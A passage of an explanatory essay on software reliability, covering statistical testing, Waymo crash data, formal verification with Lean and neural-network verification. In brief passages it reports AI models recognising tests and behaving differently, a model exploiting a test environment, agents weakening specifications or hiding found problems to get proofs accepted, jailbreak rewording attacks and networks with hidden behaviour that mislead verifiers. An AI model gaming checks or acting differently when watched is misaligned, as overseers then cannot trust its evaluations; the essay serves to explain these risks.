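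The human figure is more open to dispute. Waymo says on its safety website that it raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than a careful person in a new car. It matters less to a pedestrian, whose risk depends on the cars and drivers actually on the road.

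The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers had to judge from each crash report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of that kind per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall rate was 4% higher. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the study supports Waymo's later figures but doesn't verify them. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

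All these totals cover several years in which Waymo kept changing its software, so they describe the average of many versions. The newest version may be better or worse. An average can also hide a specific recurring failure, such as the one that led Waymo to recall its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

### The chance that the next test shows something new

The rule of three applies when no test has failed. A tester who has found several faults may instead want to know whether further testing is likely to find new ones. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953.

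Think of a biologist who catches n butterflies and wants to know the chance that the next will belong to a new species. Let f₁ be the number of species that the biologist has caught exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance is

f₁ / n

To see why, suppose that the biologist shuffles the n butterflies and looks at them one at a time. The last one is a new species only if no other butterfly in the collection belongs to that species. This is true of f₁ butterflies, and all n are equally likely to come last, so the chance is f₁/n. If the biologist has caught many species only once, there are probably many more to find.

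*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, where a "species" might be a path through the code. If a fuzzer runs a million random inputs and 40 paths turn up exactly once, the chance that the next input follows a new path is about 40 in a million. If every new kind of failure would follow a new path, the chance of finding one on the next input can't be higher than this.

That condition doesn't hold for the cinema's ticket function, whose fault is on a path that the program also takes for customers of other ages. The estimate also applies only to the fuzzer's inputs, which may be nothing like those of real users. Its advantage is that the tester only needs to know whether an output is new, not whether it is right.

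Most fuzzers also break the assumption that the inputs keep coming from the same source, because they build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimates of the remaining risk are then far too low. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The paper proposes corrected estimates that account for how a fuzzer improves as it runs.

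### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Researchers can use the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next tokens to learn about answers that never appeared in a test.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a random input would make a model rank one particular token highest. In one of their approaches, *importance sampling*, they search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then correct for having favoured them. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the tests than in normal use, each time it produces the target, they count only a thousandth of a hit.

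In the other approach, the researchers ran the model on ordinary inputs, recorded numbers from inside it, and fitted a probability distribution to them to estimate how often more extreme values would occur. Both approaches beat simple random testing, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. With about 65,000 samples per estimate, the researchers could study outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. But the models were tiny, with at most four layers, and recognising one token is much easier than recognising dangerous advice.

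Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied larger models and more realistic failures, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce the bad behaviour. This probability was tiny for most prompts but much higher for a few, and the highest value rose in a regular way as they tried more prompts.

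They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and measured the share of prompts that scored above each level. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share fell along a nearly straight line. They extended the line to estimate the highest probability they would find among many more prompts. In their tests on harmful instructions, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the forecasts could cover about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

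A forecast within a factor of ten is crude, but a company can still use it to judge whether to expect a handful of failures or thousands. Unlike the rule of three's upper limit, which holds whenever the tests are independent and representative, the forecast also requires the line to stay straight beyond the data. If the line bends, the true risk may be much higher. Ordinary programs rarely provide the data for a comparable forecast; the ticket function, for example, doesn't compute how close it came to charging the wrong price.

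### When use changes

Every method in this section that predicts failures in real use assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. It used guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster, and a number became too large for the 16 bits the program allowed for it.

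A good test result may be weak evidence about a new group of users. Suppose a chatbot passes a million random prompts, of which 100 are in Welsh. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is three in a million across all prompts, but three in a hundred for Welsh prompts alone. If the company then launches the chatbot in Wales, the first figure no longer applies.

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles in cities with almost no snow, and according to El Español the company plans to open in Toronto in 2028. Its current crash rates can't show how the cars will perform in a Canadian winter. An engineer moving a hand-written program to a new setting can at least search the code for assumptions that the change would break, as the Ariane team could have done. For a vision system, the engineer would mostly have to collect pictures of snow and test again.

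### When an attacker chooses the inputs

An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. Ordinary web pages hardly ever trigger the overflow in Firefox's tables, but an attacker who knew about it could build a page that did. A program can therefore have a failure rate of one in a trillion for ordinary users and still fail every time for someone who knows the right input.

Even an attacker who has to guess can use the rule of three in reverse. If one in 10,000 rewordings of a forbidden request gets past a chatbot's defences, an automatic tool that tries 30,000 independent rewordings has a 95% chance of success. Both written and learned systems are vulnerable to this, but developers can more often remove a known weakness from a written program.

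### When a system behaves differently under test

Random tests also give no information about real use if the system can detect them and respond differently. Volkswagen deliberately designed its emissions software to do this, using signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have kept passing the laboratory test however many times it was repeated. Researchers exposed the difference by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

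A written program can also do this by accident. Some timing faults disappear when a programmer uses a debugger to examine the program as it runs, because the debugger slows it down.

Nobody has to program a language model to treat tests differently from real use. Researchers have shown models a mixture of test conversations and real ones and asked which were which. By 2025, leading models could tell them apart much better than chance, though not perfectly. They may have learned to do this from descriptions of such tests in their training data, or from training exercises that resembled the tests.

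A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. To check whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have compared runs in which a model mentioned being tested with runs in which it didn't, and have altered the internal activity that seems to accompany recognition. In some of these experiments, models behaved worse when they showed fewer signs of recognising a test. The size of the effect varied between models and tasks, and altering internal activity can have side effects, so researchers can't reliably use these results to correct test scores.

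Testers can do the equivalent of driving the car on the road by replaying real conversations, with users' permission, and having the new model answer in place of the old one. The model then has few clues that it is in a test. This works well for ordinary questions. It is harder for agents that send emails or move money, because the tester has to imitate the outside world to prevent real harm, and the model may detect the imitation.

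## Proving that a written program meets its specification

Random tests support claims only about inputs like those the tester drew. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input because it is based on the code instead of a sample of runs. In *formal verification*, engineers state the specification in mathematical terms, define what each instruction does, and prove that every run of the program meets the specification.

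### How a proof covers every input

Suppose the cinema wants to know how many rows a school party will fill and how many people will be left over. This function fills one row at a time:

```
def fill_rows(people, seats):
    rows = 0
    left = people
    while left >= seats:
        left = left - seats
        rows = rows + 1
    return rows, left
```

The *precondition* states what must be true of the inputs. Here both must be whole numbers, with people ≥ 0 and seats ≥ 1. The *postcondition* states what must then be true of the results:

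people = rows × seats + left, and 0 ≤ left < seats

The number of rounds depends on the input, so the programmer can't follow them all. The way round this is to find a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the computer reaches the top of the loop:

people = rows × seats + left, and left ≥ 0

The proof has four steps:

1. At the start, rows is 0 and left equals people, so the equation holds. The precondition ensures that left is not negative.
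2. Suppose the invariant is true and the loop runs once more. Then left was at least as large as seats, so left − seats is not negative. The equation still holds, because (rows + 1) × seats + (left − seats) equals rows × seats + left.
3. The loop stops only when left < seats. Together with the invariant, this gives the postcondition.
4. Each round reduces left by at least 1, and left never becomes negative, so the loop must stop.

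This proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers without running the function on any of them. If the programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=`, step 3 would fail, because the loop could stop with `left` equal to `seats`. Ten people in rows of five would come out as one full row and five people left over. The ticket function had the same mistake, but here the programmer finds it without having to think of the right test.

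The proof doesn't cover a call with seats equal to 0, which would make the loop run forever. Some other part of the program has to prevent that call. The specification can also be too weak. If it omitted "left < seats", a function that fills no rows and returns everyone as left over would meet it.

Some languages let programmers write these conditions next to the code. The September release notes from Lean (2026), a programming language and proof checker, show loops annotated with the keywords `requires`, `ensures` and `invariant`.

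### Proof assistants, model checkers and static analysers

Few people could write out such steps for a large program without mistakes, so engineers use tools, which differ in what they guarantee and how much work they take to use.

With a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), people write the proof in a formal language and the computer checks every step. A small part of the assistant, called the kernel, does the final checking, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Users can prove almost any property they can state, for inputs of any size, but writing the proofs by hand can take experts years.

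A *model checker* needs much less labour, because it automatically explores every state that a finite model can reach. The two cinema tills, for example, share a record of free seats. With one seat left, each till reads the record and then, if the seat is free, sells it. These four steps can happen in six orders, four of which sell the seat twice. A model checker would find one of these four and show it to the engineer. If it finds nothing, the guarantee covers only the model, perhaps two tills and one seat, and each added till multiplies the number of states to explore.

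Engineers can combine model checking with proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by one of Lean's developers, describes Veil, a tool that searches for counterexamples as a model checker does but can also produce a proof that holds for any number of machines. While using it on Rabia, a method by which computers in a network reach agreement, Veil's makers discovered that an earlier verification contained an inconsistency two other tools had missed.

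A *sound static analyser* examines the code without running it and tracks the values each variable might take. It never misses a fault of the type it covers, such as division by zero, but it can raise false alarms. If x lies between 0 and 10, an analyser that tracks only ranges will calculate that x − x lies between −10 and 10. It will then warn that 1 / (x − x + 1) might divide by zero, although the divisor is always 1.

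In 2003, French researchers used an analyser called Astrée on 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the Airbus A340. It proved in under an hour and a half on one PC that the code had no run-time errors such as overflows. The researchers had tuned the analyser to this type of program to eliminate false alarms. The proof did not show that the code would steer the aircraft correctly, which would require a much longer specification.

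### What seL4 and CompCert achieved

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) described the first full proof that a general-purpose operating system's kernel, the core that controls what other programs can do, meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which roughly nine went into methods and tools that other projects could reuse.

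Testing and early use had exposed 16 faults in the C code. The proof effort exposed another 144, mostly simple mistakes such as typing errors and misread specifications. The finished proof showed that the C code did what the specification required on every input, as long as the compiler, some 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked as assumed. Engineers call these assumed components the proof's *trusted base*. Later work extended the seL4 proof to the machine code, which removed the compiler from the trusted base.

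Xavier Leroy addressed the compiler problem with CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. The proof covers only programs that avoid operations C leaves undefined, so it would not have helped with Regehr's empty function. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), Leroy put the work at about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years.

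Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this claim independently in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, ran each through several compilers and checked whether the results differed. It found more than 325 unknown bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code. After about six years of processor time testing CompCert, they had found no wrong-code bugs in the passes that Leroy's team had verified.

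"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time. It also reports that the compiler could generate an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof did not rule this out because its description of the processor left out the limit.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three formally verified systems that run across several machines. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

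### Fuzzing lean-zip

In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, had AI agents rewrite zlib, a compression library used in many products. According to the essay on Lean, Anthropic's Claude did this with little human guidance and no special training in proofs. It wrote a Lean version called lean-zip, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem was that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The limit came from how Claude built the proof, and a later version of the theorem on Lean's website lets the caller choose the limit. The theorem alone does not show that lean-zip makes data smaller, because it would also hold for a library that never did.

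*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation so the code would look like any other, then gave it to a Claude agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

One bug was in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that handles memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, and it calculates this sum in 64 bits. A ZIP archive records the size of its contents, and the fuzzers produced a 156-byte archive with a recorded size of 2^64 − 1 bytes. Adding 24 made the sum wrap round to 23, so the runtime would reserve only 23 bytes and the program could write far beyond them.

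The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. If the size recorded in an archive was several exabytes, the reader tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem. The crash affects one unverified part of one library, while the runtime overflow also endangered other Lean programs. The clean result for the rest of the code supports the proofs less than it appears to, because the fuzzers tested mainly for crashes and memory misuse, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems. A library that returned the wrong data without crashing might have passed most of the same runs.

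### Faults in Lean's own checker

A proof checker is also a program. If its kernel has a *soundness bug*, it can accept a proof of a false statement. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can then prove any statement, including that a faulty program is correct.

On 22 July 2026, Lean released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had cruder ways to cheat.

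Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians had long failed to settle it. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof.

The developers' postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces this to the kernel's failure to check certain arguments in definitions of nested data types. Lean normally catches such an error before the definition reaches the kernel, but a program can bypass that stage. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report and released it the same day.

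Users can guard against a faulty kernel by checking the proof with a second one that somebody else wrote. But nanoda, one such checker, had also accepted the disproof. It did check the arguments that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let this error through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week earlier, and Kumar had used an older copy. He believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

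Lean's August release fixed several more faults, and its September release blocked three ways to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted the false proof in one of these cases.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a separate problem that didn't involve the kernel. Lean has an option that uses the result of compiled code as a step in a proof. For one function that splits text, the compiled code gave a different answer from the function's mathematical definition, and the security company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean lists this option among a proof's assumptions, so a careful reader could see that the proof also relied on the compiler.

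These faults give little reason to doubt proofs written in good faith, since each exploit needed a deliberately constructed input. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) warned that anyone using Lean to certify security products would have to recheck their evidence. That is right, but rechecking old proofs with a repaired kernel mostly takes computer time.

The faults matter more when an AI system writes the proof. A system trained to get proofs accepted might exploit a bug in the checker, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited METR's test environment. Brossard reports that Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects such exploits to "keep happening". *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three other proof checkers and in five solvers, programs that many verification tools use to settle logical questions.

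A valid proof "cannot be gamed", as the essay on Lean claims, but users only know that a checker accepted the proof. In November, an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone can read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that confidence in such a proof depends on the kernel, and on the low chance that kernels written in different programming languages share a bug.

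### Fetzer's objection

Even a perfect checker would leave doubt about how the computer itself behaves. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer, like Regehr, distinguished a physical computer from the mathematical description that a proof is about. Only observation can show whether the computer behaves as described, so he concluded that nobody can verify, in the absolute sense, what a program will do when it runs.

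The article angered many computer scientists, some of whom replied that nobody in the field had claimed otherwise. Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, attributed the dispute to the gap between a mathematical model and the thing it models, a gap that exists throughout applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge is also reasoning about a model, and must check separately whether the steel matches it.

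Fetzer was right about the logic, but proof is still useful. Every program on a processor uses the same set of instructions, so billions of hours of other people's computing give evidence that the instructions work. A new program has no such record, but a proof lets the program's author rely on the evidence about the processor instead of gathering new evidence from scratch.

Sometimes a proof's model of the hardware leaves out something important. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two processor weaknesses disclosed in 2018. To save time, processors carry out some instructions before they know whether the program needs them. They discard the unneeded results, but traces remain in the cache, and an attacker can work out secrets by measuring how long later operations take. A program could leak secrets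 this way despite an error-free proof if the proof's model left out timing.

Engineers can include more of the hardware in the model. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) does this for xv6, a small operating system used mainly for teaching. But the proof never covers the physical chip itself, so engineers still need to test verified software on real machines.

### How far AI has lowered the cost

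Proving software correct was so expensive that most companies never considered it. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an experiment in using language models to write such proofs for a function that builds a table for decompressing files. Several models could prove strong properties of the function in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

The function was small, and the models had to rewrite parts of it to make the proof easier. The finished program ran ten times slower than the standard one. The author also warned that the effort might grow steeply in larger systems.

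Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. They gave language models thousands of formal specifications and, for each one, asked for code and a proof that the code met it. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with highly automated proofs, but only 27% in Lean. Models have improved a good deal since then.

Some larger projects report how much time they saved:

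| Project | With AI | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof about the safety checks of Move, a language for financial contracts (39,000 lines) | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months, estimated |
| Draft of a mathematical theory, detailed enough for AI to formalise | $70, two hours of computing and a day of review | About five days of human work |
| Proof about one stage of a compiler (7,800 lines) | About 96 hours | None given |

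The figures come from Lean's website, *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) and *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), which cites the compiler project. None comes from a controlled experiment. The Move comparison rests on an estimate, and the compiler project had a closely related proof to adapt. Even so, a severalfold saving would make proof practical for much more software.

The effort needed to get the specification right has fallen less. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that agents tended to weaken what they had to prove, or add unjustified assumptions, if this got the proof through the checker. Dropping "left < seats" from the cinema's postcondition would be an example of such weakening. The xv6 team found that its agents made too many hidden assumptions to review, and sometimes found a serious problem but did not report it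 until somebody asked.

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software, and a tool confirmed all 49,280 statements that the proofs required. But one agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys. The program could open a connection to OpenSSH, a standard program for secure remote access, but its first encrypted message failed. No specification had mentioned the order of the fields, and the fault appeared only when the two programs tried to communicate.

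### Which bugs a proof can remove

A particular piece of code can be free of bugs relative to a particular specification. In such cases, the continuity claim is wrong that nobody will ever remove all the bugs from software. The proof of `fill_rows` shows that the function never gives a wrong answer, provided that the caller respects the precondition and the trusted base works as assumed. Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program.

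Proof helps more when people can easily state what they want. "Never use memory after releasing it" is a short rule that applies to nearly every program, so developers could in principle rid a browser of such bugs without agreeing on everything else the browser should do. Saxe's hospital is harder because somebody has to decide and write down who may see which records before there is anything to prove.

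The continuity claim is much more plausible for a whole product, because its developers would have to specify everything that users care about, and the trusted base would still contain hardware and probably some unverified code. But a proof greatly narrows the search for the remaining bugs. After the fuzzing of lean-zip, engineers knew to look at the archive reader and the runtime, and a fix to the runtime protects every program that uses it.

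## Proving properties of a neural network

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula, so engineers can prove statements about it just as they can about `fill_rows`. Finding a postcondition worth proving is harder. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a cat, so researchers usually prove a much weaker property called *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input never change the answer. If f(x) is the class that the network gives to an image x, the network is locally robust at x, for a chosen distance ε, when

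f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from x by at most ε

With ε = 1/255, each pixel may become one shade lighter or darker, and a proof rules out every adversarial example in that range. Testing could not do this, because even a 28-by-28-pixel image has about 10^374 such variants.

Local robustness is only a small part of what people mean by "correct". A network that labels every image a cat is locally robust everywhere. If a network mislabels x, a proof of robustness shows that it also mislabels all the variants. The proof doesn't apply when the picture is turned slightly or dimmed by a tenth, because either change alters many pixels by more than one shade.

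### A proof by hand

Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first unit returns a value between 0 and 1. The second unit's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so it returns a value between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second unit's smallest value from the first unit's largest shows that y is at most 1. This bound is correct but too weak, because the first unit returns 1 only when x is 1, and the second then returns 0.5. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x, which is also why the static analyser raised a false alarm over x −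 x.

The engineer can get a better answer by splitting the range at 0.5, where the second unit switches on:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the units return x and 0, so y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, they return x and x − 0.5, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

So y never exceeds 0.5, which proves the property. Splitting helps because a network is a linear formula once the state of every unit is fixed, and the maximum of a linear formula is easy to find. Verification tools automate this as *branch and bound*. They calculate a bound, stop if it proves the property, and otherwise split the problem in two and repeat on each part.

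Better bounds reduce the need to split. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is never less than αz, so in this example

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

Over the whole range, a slope of 0 gives a limit of 1, a slope of 0.5 gives 0.75, and a slope of 1 gives 0.5, which proves the property without any splitting. Some tools search for the best slopes automatically. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, an enclosure is safe to use if it contains every output the network can produce. If it is too loose, it causes a false alarm, as with a static analyser.

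### Reluplex and the cost of splitting

Each unit whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have 2^300, or about 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. As with the coNP-complete problems in Yao's paper, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

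The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose that a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and a rule requires at least one of them to be 1. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if the choice obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. A puzzle may have hundreds of rules of this kind, some of them with 1 − a in place of a. A network can add up the results, and further units can exclude values between 0 and 1. The total equals the number of rules only if some choice obeys them all. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve any such puzzle fast, which computer scientists have been trying to do since the 1970s. But a programmer could write the same puzzle as a few lines of ordinary code, so this difficulty isn't special to learned systems.

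Most cases are also easier than the worst case. Reluplex, a tool built by Katz and colleagues, at first lets units break the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

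That property is more useful than local robustness. The networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, so engineers can state a safety rule that covers a whole range of situations. Nobody can write such a rule in terms of the pixels of a photograph.

### What the tools could prove by 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly contest called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, whose main part had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a good deal between sets of questions:

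| Networks | Weights in each | Time limit per question | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
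| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

In 2017, answering the ACAS Xu questions took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Each question now takes at most two minutes with any of three tools.

The number of weights doesn't predict difficulty well. The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table, probably because some of its questions let only a few pixels change, which leaves few units whose state is uncertain. The rows aren't strictly comparable either, because the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets were proposed with many easy questions already removed.

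Verifiers are also programs, and they have bugs. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer questions. Its answers may be right, but almost none of those questions have a known counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also look perfect. On other sets, ACT lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers. Even the winner lost points once, on questions whose counterexamples were deliberately made hard to find. Vibecheck came second with no such penalties, although two researchers had produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks Lean proofs.

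Proving robustness for one image shows little about how well a network does overall, so researchers also report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool can prove local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report that, among networks trained to make such proofs easier, the best had a certified accuracy of 66% for changes of up to two shades and 35% for changes of up to eight. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Training for provable robustness also leads to many more mistakes on unaltered images. These networks labelled 84% and 57% of them correctly, while networks trained without regard to proof exceed 95%.

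### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem of size in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) by not examining the weights. They turn any classifier f into a new one, g. To label an image, g makes thousands of copies, adds random noise to each, labels them with f, and returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy, and suppose that p is more than one half. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then g gives the same label to every image within a distance of

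r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, r is about 0.5.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who moves the image moves the whole cloud with it. In the worst case, all the copies with a different label lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. That boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the cloud's centre, and the original label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary.

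The formula is exact, but g can only estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the rule of three gives a p of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which makes r about 1.4. A small chance remains that the sample was unrepresentative and the guarantee is false, but researchers can make this chance as small as they like by using more copies.

Smoothing avoids Dijkstra's objection to black boxes by changing the mechanism, since averaging over noise prevents sudden jumps whatever f does. However, each answer takes thousands of runs, and the noise hides detail. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a distance of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a second network to remove the noise before classification. That distance is small for a photograph made up of about 150,000 numbers, because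 an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each number by only a third of one brightness level.

The idea also works for other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to attacks that alter the labels in the training data.

### When the arithmetic differs from the proof

Most verifiers treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds every result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to produce false guarantees. They darkened a picture until a verifier could only just guarantee that no permitted variant of it would change the network's label. They then found the permitted variant that came closest to changing the label and shifted its pixels at random by less than a millionth. Rounding errors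 were then enough to change the label. They found such pairs of images for each of five common ways of running the network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports false guarantees even for test images that had not been darkened.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked a verifier by exploiting rounding errors in the solver it relied on. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when the computer adds numbers in a particular order or with a particular precision. With these networks, they misled every verifier they tested, including ones that handle their own rounding correctly.

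These attacks need either a carefully chosen input or a malicious network, so they don't show that most guarantees are false. But they matter to a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger. Engineers can include the rounding in the proof, or run the network in whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition makes no difference. The gap between the network as proved and the network as run is much like the one between seL4's C code and its machine code, which later proofs closed.

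### Transformers and language

The vision transformers in the contest have the same basic design as language models, but only two or three layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) described checks on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The checks tested whether small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt could change the next token. For one size of change, the method certified that they could not in 20 of 50 samples.

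That isn't quite a proof, because the method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but searches for counterexamples showed that some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the searches found no wrong certificates. The result also covers only one token at a time, and replacing a word would normally change the numbers by much more than the method allows. The leading models of 2026 are probably thousands of times larger than GPT-2. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers that work on large networks usually do so by giving up the ability to prove every true property.

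The other difficulty is how to state a property of language, and a larger computer would not remove it. One set of problems in VNN-COMP concerns small networks that sort sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers took a question of this kind, reworded it in different ways, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained these lists and asked whether the network gives the right answer for every point in the box.

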